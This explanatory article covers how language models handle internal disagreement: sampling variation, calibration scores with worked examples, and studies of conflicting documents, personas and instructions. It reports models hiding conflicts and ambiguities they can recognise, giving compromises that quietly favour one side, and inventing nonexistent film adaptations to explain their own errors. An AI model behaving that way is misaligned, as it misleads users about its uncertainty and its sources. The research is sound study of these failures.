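# When an AI model disagrees with itself: showing users the uncertainty instead of settling it silently

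## What internal disagreement is and how stated confidence is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness. The model may therefore give different answers to the same question. Researchers study this variation by sampling, which means asking the same question several times.

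Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened. Sampled ten times, the model answers 1931 six times, 1932 three times and 1937 once, but the user sees only "1931". This is an example of internal disagreement, meaning a conflict between answers, sources, instructions, lines of reasoning or member models within the system that produces one reply. Silent resolution is choosing one side of such a conflict without telling the user about it. A system surfaces the disagreement when it tells the user that the conflict exists and, ideally, what it is about.

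Intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled again, here 0.6 for 1931. Decisiveness is how confident a statement sounds to a reader, also from 0 to 1. "The bridge opened in 1931" scores close to 1, and a hedge such as "probably" or "I think" would lower the score. The unhedged reply therefore sounds more confident than the model's intrinsic confidence justifies. The opposite failure is to put "probably" in front of every answer, even those the model gives ten times out of ten, so that readers can no longer use the word to tell which answers are uncertain.

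### Majority voting as silent resolution

In an ordinary chat, the user sees only one sample and has nothing to compare it with. Given the figures above, four users in ten would read 1932 or 1937, worded just as firmly. Systems that draw several samples usually choose the answer by vote.

The standard method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, sampled 40 outputs and returned the most frequent final answer. This works because correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. In one example, the model had to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. It answered 40 miles when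 it always took the most probable next token, but two sampled solutions both reached the correct answer of 25. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting among sampled answers is a good way to choose one, but it discards the count. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winner correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. A system that shows only the winner gives the same reply whether ten samples split six, three and one or all agree.

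*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes agreement as a statistic whose precision depends on the number of samples. Ten samples can only measure agreement in steps of 0.1. If six of the ten answer 1931, the standard error is about 0.15, so another ten could easily give that answer four or eight times. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since a model can repeat the same wrong year ten times.

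### Where disagreement arises

Comparing repeated samples is one way to find disagreement. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a common classification of knowledge conflicts. Under it, the bridge example is an *intra-memory* conflict, one within what the model absorbed in training. If the system also runs a web search and a page gives 1932, the page contradicts the model's memory, which is a *context-memory* conflict. If one page gives 1931 and another gives 1932, the pages contradict each other, which is an *inter-context* conflict.

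Instructions can also conflict: the company that deploys the model may ask for short replies without caveats, while the user asks to see every doubt. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer, and in that trace it may argue for 1931, then for 1932, before settling on one of them. Finally, in a panel, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, and a model called the synthesiser merges their answers into one reply.

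The extra computation needed to show users a disagreement depends on where it occurs. Conflicting documents, traces and panel answers already exist as text when the system writes its reply, so it could mention them with little extra computation. A conflict between samples exists only as probabilities until the system generates the additional samples.

### Why the answers differ

Three causes can produce the same spread of years, and each calls for a different sentence to the user.

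The first cause is missing knowledge. The training data may have rarely mentioned the bridge, so that 1931 is little better than a guess, and a fitting reply is "I am not sure of the year; 1931 is my best guess." The second is an ambiguous question. If the ceremony took place in 1931 and traffic began in 1932, the model should say "It depends on what you mean by opened." The third is a contested value. This hardly applies to a date, but it would apply if the user asked whether the bridge was worth the money. More facts would not necessarily settle that, so a useful reply names the positions. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) draw a similar distinction, though their third kind is doubt about how the model ought to behave. They argue that a model cannot choose the right hedge from a single confidence number.

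*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easy test for contested questions: could one person reasonably accept all the answers at once? If so, the reply should combine them without presenting them as a debate. If the sources give opposing opinions or research findings, the reply should describe the dispute neutrally.

Much of the literature uses two older terms, *epistemic* uncertainty for a lack of knowledge and *aleatoric* uncertainty for what lies in the question or the world. These terms give little guidance on what to tell a user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends declining to answer when uncertainty is aleatoric, and retrieval or more training when it is epistemic. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) assigns a clarifying question to aleatoric uncertainty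 and declining to epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other and lose their meaning once a system can converse with its user. It seems safer to name the causes of uncertainty directly.

Samples can only partly show why a model disagrees with itself. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 ways of estimating uncertainty on five models, using 539 triplets of related questions. Each triplet has one version with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. All 16 methods did worse when the test included the second or third version.

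The methods erred in opposite directions on the two versions. Asked to name a desert animal, a well-informed model may answer camel, scorpion or fennec fox. If there are N equally good answers, each gets a probability of about 1/N, so the measured uncertainty grows with log N even though nothing is wrong. When the question was vague, the model often settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so ten identical answers may hide an ambiguity. In the bridge example, a split of six, three and one is therefore a reason to look for a cause, and ten matching answers would be less reassuring than they appear.

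Baan and colleagues had the model make the diagnosis itself. They put ten samples into a new prompt and told the model to answer, ask for clarification or decline. With the best prompt for each of six models, and a second round of sampling after any clarification, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points, excluding questions on which the model declined. The choice between asking and declining worked less well. Across the models, 55% to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were really ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. Sometimes a model explained its own errors by inventing an ambiguity. For example, after naming several actors for one role, it cited film adaptations that do not exist. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that models tended to attribute their uncertainty to the question and seldom to their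 own lack of ability.

### The possible replies

Whatever the cause, a system has five basic options, and it can combine some of them.

| Reply | Possible wording for the bridge | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one | "The bridge opened in 1931." | The samples agree and the question has one reading |
| Hedge | "The bridge probably opened in 1931." | One answer leads, but the model lacks firm knowledge |
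| Show the alternatives | "Probably 1931, though 1932 is also possible." | A second answer has real support, or the matter is contested |
| Ask | "Do you mean the ceremony or the first traffic?" | The user's intention decides the answer |
| Abstain | "I do not know the year reliably." | No answer has enough support to be useful |

Researchers do not always keep these apart. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle questions without a clear answer, counts both requests for clarification and replies that set out several perspectives as appropriate abstention. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch unjustified direct answers, but it means that an "abstention rate" can include replies that gave the user a good deal of information.

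Unless prompted otherwise, models nearly always pick one answer. In Baan and colleagues' experiments, models replying normally asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared this habit with the ability to spot ambiguity. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real Google searches. Most models did fairly well when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, often recognising 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply told to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even the models that sought clarification most often did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved passages made them ask for clarification even less often.

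Su and Cardie conclude that models detect ambiguity without showing it, and suspect that training rewards a confident answer more than a clarifying question. The evidence for detection is weaker than it appears, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to reply "ambiguous" whenever someone raises the possibility. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old, and neither study covers the flagship models of 2026. Still, both studies suggest that models resolve ambiguity silently by default.

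### Where a confidence number comes from

To choose among the five replies, a system needs to estimate how much to trust an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three signals: the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words or figures, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. Users see only the last two. Agreement between samples is another signal, and semantic entropy refines it by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. These signals can differ, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless we know which signal the researchers tested.

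Researchers can also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple measurement, often a linear formula fitted to labelled examples, that estimates a property from the activations, such as whether the coming answer is likely to be right. Steering means adding a chosen list of numbers, a *direction*, to the activations to change the model's behaviour, such as making it hedge more. Neither method has to alter the model's stored weights. Both depend on well-chosen contrasting examples. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, pairs a clear question with an almost identical one that lacks a phrase needed to determine the answer, such as a year or an edition number.

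### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Three scores are common in this field. For every answer, each score uses a confidence p between 0 and 1 and a verdict y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 0.7, 70% are right. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

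calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Zero is the best possible value.

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Confident errors raise the score sharply, since a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum at 0.9 confidence but only 0.09 at 0.3. A model minimises its expected score by stating the true probability that it is right, so trainers can also turn the score into a reward.

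*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures *discrimination*, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

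Now take 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and three models that differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all 100 (60 right) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 on 50 (45 right), 0.3 on 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.99 on 50 (45 right), 0.8 on 50 (15 right) | 0.295 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

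Model A has no calibration error because its stated confidence is always 0.6 and 60% of its answers are correct. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every correct answer has the same confidence as every incorrect one. Its Brier score is (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24.

Model B is equally well calibrated, since it is right on 45 of the 50 answers it gives 90% confidence (90%) and on 15 of the 50 it gives 30% (30%). Its 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the two tie in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 15 × 5 = 75. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. The squared errors add up to 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 15, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.15.

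Model C ranks the answers in the same order as B, but its confidence numbers are inflated. Its AUROC is therefore the same as B's, while its Brier score is worse than A's. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a probe, which reads a model's activations, can also have either calibration or discrimination without the other.

The Brier score reflects both properties and can be split into three components, which *EpiCaR* (2026) calls calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With 60% of the answers right, the uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Resolution lowers the score when a model sorts its answers into groups whose accuracy differs from the average. Model A has only one group, so its resolution is zero. Model B has two groups, each 0.3 away from the average accuracy of 0.6, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, which lowers its score from 0.24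 to 0.15. Model C has the same resolution, but its bad calibration adds about 0.13 to its score.

An AUROC of 0.81 is realistic, since Yona and colleagues reviewed published values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. Even in that range, abstaining can withhold many right answers. If model B abstains whenever its confidence is 0.3, its error rate falls from 40% to 10%, but it also withholds 15 of its 60 right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28%. This loss of right answers is their main argument for hedging over abstaining, since a hedged answer remains available to the user.

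Some researchers disagree about which score should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful in deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Yona and colleagues would put discrimination ahead of calibration, and would also plot how many right answers a system gives up at each error rate. Both properties seem necessary for telling users about a disagreement, because discrimination helps them see which answers to check and calibration helps them judge how likely those answers are to be wrong.

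All three scores also require someone to mark the answers right or wrong. On ambiguous questions, the mark depends on which reading the marker accepts. Baan and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Flash's standard answers were right 59.1% of the time when marked against one randomly chosen reading of each question, and 75.6% of the time when any reading counted. The same stated confidence could look too high under the first rule and too low under the second. Answers to questions about contested values may be impossible to mark as right or wrong. A faithfulness score avoids this problem by comparing the wording of a reply with how much the model's own samples vary, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

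Developers rarely publish even the simple calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe their search as illustrative and may have missed isolated cases.

Publishing a model's calibration error would not be enough, however, because a model can bring it to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this combination of zero calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5 a degenerate case. Similarly, an assistant that begins every reply with "probably" may be accurate over 100 answers, but the word doesn't help the reader tell which ones are wrong. A reader with time to check only 50 of the 100 answers would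 find 35 of the 40 errors by checking the 50 that model B marked 0.3. With model A, the reader would have to pick at random and would find about 20.

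## Conflicting documents and conflicting instructions

The pages a system retrieves often contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of general-knowledge questions bring up contradictory evidence even when the question is clear. Instructions can conflict too. Models often recognise these conflicts when asked about them, but usually don't mention them in the reply.

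### Two documents with incompatible answers

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small language model a question and two documents that answered it differently. In one case, document 1 said that Ireland gained independence in 1922 and document 2 said 1985. The model answered from document 2 and did not mention the other date.

The questions came from a benchmark that Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) introduced in *FaithEval*. They took questions and passages from ten existing datasets and had a language model rewrite each passage to support a different answer. After human annotators checked the results, about 1,500 questions remained, each with an original passage and a rewritten one.

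Assefa and Cho mainly studied Qwen3.5 0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and repeated part of the work on Google's Gemma 3 1B. Their small size made it practical to search every layer for signs of the choice. Small models are also less likely to have learned the answers in training. Without the documents, Qwen gave neither document's answer on 1,131 of 1,386 usable questions.

### How the source-choice direction is found

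Qwen processes text through a stack of 24 layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. Assefa and Cho looked for a direction in those activations that would show which document the model was answering from:

1. They ran 500 questions, each with the documents in both orders, and kept the replies whose text matched the answer in only one document.
2. They took the model's activations at the tokens where it stated its answer. Using 235 training replies, they computed one average for answers from document 1 (μ₁) and another for answers from document 2 (μ₂).
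3. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1: v = (μ₂ − μ₁) / ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖.
4. They scored each new reply by how far its activations r pointed along that direction, r · v. A high score indicates document 2 and a low score document 1.

The direction worked best at layer 13, where it reached an AUROC of 0.994 on questions not used to fit it. This means that 99.4% of the time, a randomly chosen reply that used document 2 scores higher than one that used document 1. The AUROC does not measure whether the answers were true or how confident the model was. The direction worked about equally well in the benchmark's original document order (0.993) and in the swapped order (0.997). This suggests that it tracked choice rather than truth or position, which the original order alone could not show because document 1 is the original passage there.

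This is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds. Assefa and Cho measured the activations while the model was writing its answer, and readings from the end of the prompt or the first token of the reply were much weaker. They labeled each answer by matching its text to the documents, so anyone with both documents could usually identify the source by reading the answer. In a follow-up on 30 questions, a preference for the first token of one answer typically appeared around layer 4 or 5, well before layer 13. The direction therefore seems to record a choice that has begun to form in earlier layers.

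Steering gives better evidence that the direction has a role in the choice. At each selected token, Assefa and Cho added the direction to the activations h, scaled by a strength δ and by the typical size of the activations there:

new h = h + δ × RMS(h) × v

The test ran each of 100 questions once in each document order, for 200 runs in total. Without steering, the model answered from document 2 in 51.5% of runs. Steering at δ = +3 raised that share to 74.7%: 41 answers moved from document 1 to document 2, and one moved the other way. Steering at δ = −3 lowered the share to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction of the same size left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%.

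The effect was much weaker on Gemma. Steering changed the source in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction, though 27 of the 28 changes went the expected way. Assefa and Cho also traced the direction in Qwen to about 156 neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, whose outputs push the activations towards one document or the other. The push was stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed.

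### Whether the model mentions the conflict

For the disclosure test, Assefa and Cho told Qwen to notify the user of "any conflict or mismatch in the documents". They ran all 1,500 questions and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to sort the replies.

| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one side as the answer | 707 | 47.1% |
| Describes the conflict and leaves the question open | 336 | 22.4% |
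| Describes the conflict but favours one document | 193 | 12.9% |
| Stops before it is complete | 181 | 12.1% |
| Weak or unclear | 83 | 5.5% |

The model described the conflict in 35.3% of cases and left the question open in 22.4%. Replies cut off by a length limit lower these figures somewhat. Without them, the model described the conflict in about 40% of cases, but it still gave a one-sided answer more often than that, despite an explicit instruction to disclose the conflict. The instruction did help, since only 10.9% of replies acknowledged the conflict in an earlier run with a prompt that did not ask for disclosure.

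Choosing a source and disclosing the conflict seem to depend on different internal states. The best signal for source choice was at layer 13, at the answer tokens, while the best one for disclosure was at layer 17, at the last token before the reply began. Gemma showed a similar pattern, with source choice at layer 12 and disclosure at layer 17. The replies also show that the two behaviors are separable, because 193 of them described the conflict and still chose a document.

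The internal evidence suggests this separation but doesn't establish it. The two measurements used different prompts and different token positions, and either difference could change which layer has the strongest signal. A more direct test would steer the choice of source and check whether the rate of disclosure stays the same. The disclosure signal is also weaker. It separated replies that left the question open from one-sided answers with an AUROC of about 0.85, but the AUROC was only 0.615 for replies that described the conflict and still favoured one document. The direction may therefore track whether the model refuses to choose more than whether it mentions the conflict.

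Assefa and Cho then tried to restore disclosure by steering the model. They took 109 questions on which Qwen had not followed the instruction and had given neither answer when tested without documents. Steering along the layer-17 direction made the model describe the conflict in 20 cases, or 29 at a higher strength. Adding a second direction at layer 23, chosen to keep replies from reverting to one side, raised this to 46. In 27 of those 46, the model left the question open. Another 56 replies remained one-sided.

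Steering corrected 42% of these failures. But every test question had contradictory documents, so the result doesn't show whether the same steering would make the model report conflicts between documents that agree. That would be a serious fault in a product, where many documents agree.

Assefa and Cho suggest monitoring for replies that have a strong source-choice signal but don't mention a conflict. If a system has the retrieved documents, comparing their text may be simpler. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash label whether each document supports or contradicts a given claim. On 2,293 test cases, this method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. It needs extra model calls but no access to activations.

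### Larger models and real contradictions

A model with 0.8 billion parameters may simply be bad at following instructions. Results from larger models on the same data vary widely. Ming and colleagues told 18 models to answer "conflict" if the documents disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so in 89.35% of cases on average, and Microsoft's Phi-3 models in 5.8%. The instruction made the task easier than ordinary disclosure because it included the exact word to give. It also tested detection more than explanation, since a user who sees only the word "conflict" doesn't learn what the documents disagree about.

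FaithEval's contradictions are also artificial. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) collects 253 questions based on real contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. Both passages come from Wikipedia, so neither is obviously more trustworthy. In one example, the passages differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. In another, the reader must subtract 1,195 deaths from the 1,959 people aboard the *Lusitania* to see that one passage contradicts the number of survivors given in the other.

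Human reviewers checked five models' answers to 48 of the questions. When the prompt asked only for an answer based on the two passages, 2% to 10% of replies gave both answers as conflicting without favouring either. A prompt that drew attention to contradictions raised the best model, Llama 3 70B, from 10.4% to 43.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%, while it reached only 17.6% on contradictions that required reasoning to detect. GPT-4 Turbo improved only from 6.3% to 10.4%. These scores slightly understate how often the models disclosed a conflict, because a reply that gave both answers but preferred one counted as only partially correct.

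Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They split each reply into individual claims and checked each claim against every document. Between 50% and 56% of the claims had at least one document supporting them and at least one opposing them. Prompting the models for balance barely changed this share. It fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini under the strongest prompt, and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

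This measure gives credit for a qualified claim, such as "most people should be vaccinated, with exceptions for severe allergies", if each document supports part of it. But it checks each claim alone, so a reply that puts the two sides in separate sentences could still score badly. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the conflicts went unmentioned, though it does suggest that asking for balance is not enough to make individual claims more cautious.

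Conflicting evidence can also lower accuracy. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared answers given with helpful evidence to answers given when evidence sources conflicted. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 46.7% in one setting and fell substantially in the others. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model disclosed the conflict. Still, if the model picks the wrong side this often, users have good reason to want to know that the sources disagreed.

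### Two personas with equal authority

Unlike conflicting documents, conflicting instructions may have no fact that settles them. If a developer's instruction outranks a user's, the model has a rule to follow. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) removed that rule by giving models two opposed personas of equal authority in one prompt.

The study used eight pairs of conflicting personas. One pair combined a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible with a seller who wants the highest price. Others combined a conservative with a progressive, a risk-taker with a cautious decision-maker, and an analyst who reports every figure with an explainer who leaves figures out. Each pair came with 20 ordinary tasks, ten intended to draw out each persona, and one direct question about whether the two were compatible.

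The five models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each answered every task three times, under three wordings of the combined instruction and with the personas in both orders, for a planned total of 14,400 task replies. Lee and colleagues also ran each persona alone to confirm that it moved answers towards its own end of the scale.

A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled whether each reply acknowledged the conflict, how the reply resolved it, and which persona it favoured. The persona score ranged from −2 (entirely the first persona of the pair) to +2 (entirely the second).

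When asked directly, the models described the personas as incompatible or in tension in 72% of cases. In task replies, they declared a conflict in only 22% of cases, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and did neither in 42%. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap between its direct answers and its task replies, and Gemini Flash-Lite disclosed the conflict most often.

One persona dominated 45% of task replies. Another 30% looked like compromises, 23% answered from each side in turn, and in 2% the model declined or asked the user to choose. Across all pairs, the two sides dominated about equally often, but the split within a pair could be very uneven. In the buyer and seller pair, the buyer dominated 48% of replies and the seller 14%.

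Of the 4,348 replies that the judge labelled as compromises, 35% still leaned to one side of the midpoint. In the buyer and seller pair, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer, though that pair had only 136 compromises. Users would have more trouble noticing the bias in these replies than in an openly one-sided answer, because the replies appear to account for both interests.

The way the prompt combined the personas also affected how replies handled the conflict. Lee and colleagues measured differences in the mix of resolution types on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The three ways of combining the personas differed by 0.283 on average, while simple paraphrases of one instruction differed by 0.032. Presenting the personas separately led to more replies that answered from each side in turn, while merging their traits into one description led to more one-sided replies.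 The average lean changed much less, so a prompt can make a reply look more balanced without making it much more neutral.

### How large is the gap between recognition and disclosure?

The 72% and 22% figures do not measure quite the same thing. For the direct question, the judge counted a reply as acknowledging the conflict if it said that the personas were incompatible, in tension, or unable to coexist fully. The 22% figure for task replies excludes those that mentioned only a tension. Including them raises it to 58% and shrinks the gap from 50 percentage points to 14. That adjustment may go too far, since even a brief mention of tension counted, so a fair estimate of the gap is probably between 14 and 50 points.

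Asking a model directly whether two roles can be satisfied together also invites it to say no, because the question suggests that they might conflict. Every pair of personas in the test really was opposed, so we don't know how often the models would have reported a conflict between compatible ones, as Su and Cardie's models often did with clear questions.

The task prompts, however, discouraged models from pointing out that their two roles conflicted. One ended with "Respond to the user as this single person, in the first person," so a model that explained the conflict would arguably be disobeying. People can also hold conflicting aims, and a reply in character may reasonably balance them without comment. The experiment shows what happens when a developer writes such a prompt, but models may hide conflicts less often in ordinary conversation.

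The judging adds further uncertainty. Lee and colleagues compared five judge models on 120 replies and chose DeepSeek-V3.2 because it was close to the majority view of the others. The judges agreed well on which persona a reply favoured, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well on the type of resolution, where kappa was 0.62. A second judge, GLM-5.2, found nearly the same share of dominance (47%) but placed 54% of compromises off the midpoint, compared with DeepSeek-V3.2's 35%. Many compromises do seem to lean towards one persona, but the exact share depends on the judge. Two checks that needed no judge gave some support. In one, Lee and colleagues counted digits and statistics and found far fewer in the combined analyst and explainer replies than in those of the analyst alone.

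*ConInstruct* deals with some of these weaknesses by using requirements that clearly contradict each other. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built it by adding contradictory constraints to 100 detailed instructions. One instruction asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. The detection test combines the 100 original instructions, which have no conflicts, with 864 that have one conflict each.

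Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected conflicts with an F1 score of 87.3%. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model finds. A model that reported a conflict every time would score about 67%, so Claude showed some ability to tell the cases apart. But when He and colleagues gave it contradictory instructions to carry out, it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and settling the conflict openly in 9%. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Models also tended to follow whichever constraint came later, so the order of the user's requirements could decide the result.

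The gap between recognizing a conflict and disclosing it therefore appears in a larger model tested with proper controls. None of these studies tested the flagship models of autumn 2026, so the gap's current size is uncertain.

### The cost of asking for disclosure

An obvious remedy is to tell models to report conflicts. He and colleagues added a prompt that told the model to check for contradictions and ask the user about any it found.

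| Model | Asks about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asks about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asks when there is no conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The false alarms matter more when real conflicts are rare. If 5 of every 100 instructions contained a contradiction, GPT-4o with this prompt would generate questions about nearly all 5. It would also generate questions about 38 of the 95 consistent instructions, so users would soon learn to ignore the questions.

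Ming and colleagues found a smaller drawback with documents. When they kept the instruction to answer "conflict" but supplied consistent passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. Disclosure rates alone are therefore a poor target for developers. A useful test has to include cases without a conflict and measure how often the model reports one anyway.

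### When a model should settle the conflict

Sometimes one source is plainly worse, and the model should choose the other. A page that dates Irish independence to 1985 is wrong, and a reply that presents 1922 and 1985 as two open possibilities would mislead the reader. Replies that reject the wrong date get no credit under the strictest measures above. In *Hidden Commitment*, the 22.4% figure covers only replies that left the question open. For questions with a known answer, the broader 35.3% figure seems better, because it includes replies that describe the conflict and still choose an answer. Neutrality is a more reasonable standard in WikiContradict, where both passages have similar standing.

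This objection may justify choosing a side, but it doesn't justify hiding the conflict from the user. It also assumes that the model can tell which source is worse. Qwen knew neither answer to most of its questions, so it usually had no knowledge of its own to support its choice. Larger models know more, but GPT-5.1's loss of accuracy suggests that they are often misled too. Counting sources isn't a safe way to choose either, because several pages may copy the same error, just as agents in a panel may give in to a mistaken majority.

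*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether models can recognise the reason for a conflict. The main reasons were several valid answers, a contested topic, outdated information and a false source. In earlier work, telling a model the reason improved its replies by about 24 points. But models have trouble identifying the reason themselves. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent model, was right 70.0% of the time. Eleven cheaper models that choose from fixed options scored between 50.0% and 67.0%, and they were less reliable at detecting a planted false source.

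With an error rate of about 30%, a system that silently drops the source it rates worse will sometimes drop the better one, and the user will have no way to notice. Briefly mentioning the rejected source lets the user correct the mistake. How much to say should depend on why the sources disagree and how the user will use the answer.

| Conflict | Should the model choose? | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
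| One page is out of date | Yes | "The fee is now £12. An older page gives £10." |
| One document is plainly wrong | Yes | "Ireland became independent in 1922. Document 2 gives 1985, which is an error." |
| Two sources of similar standing disagree | No | "One passage says two monks know the recipe and the other says three." |
| The topic is contested | No | "Designers disagree: it keeps people browsing, but makes pages harder to navigate." |
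| Two requirements clash and the task is quick to redo | Yes, for now | "I wrote five sentences, since your request also asks for ten. I can write the longer version." |
| Two roles have opposed interests | No | "I can't advise you as both buyer and seller. Which are you?" |

If the system found the pages itself, it could reasonably leave an obviously unreliable one out of a casual answer. The case for disclosing a conflict is stronger when the user supplied the documents, because the user may rely on the faulty one elsewhere. *Thomson* (2026) uses FaithEval's contradictory documents because a lawyer who gives a model a case file needs to know that two documents in it disagree, even if the model can guess which is right.

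For conflicting instructions, He and colleagues consider a clarifying question the best response because it leaves the decision with the user. That seems right when the task is long or costly, or when the model would otherwise have to take sides between two people. For a short email, it is usually more helpful to write one version and mention which requirement it breaks. The user then has something to work with, and if there was no real conflict, they have read one unnecessary sentence instead of going through an extra exchange.

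## Asking the same question many times

To find out whether a chatbot's answers contradict each other, someone has to ask it the same question more than once. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, did this every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026, and other researchers have used repeated questioning to measure uncertainty.

### Chatbots whose answers change from day to day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff marked the chatbots' replies by hand on five criteria. A chatbot is consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question. It is transparent if it communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges its limits and separates fact from opinion. The other criteria are factuality, timeliness and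 civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive topics. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek and describes several of their errors.

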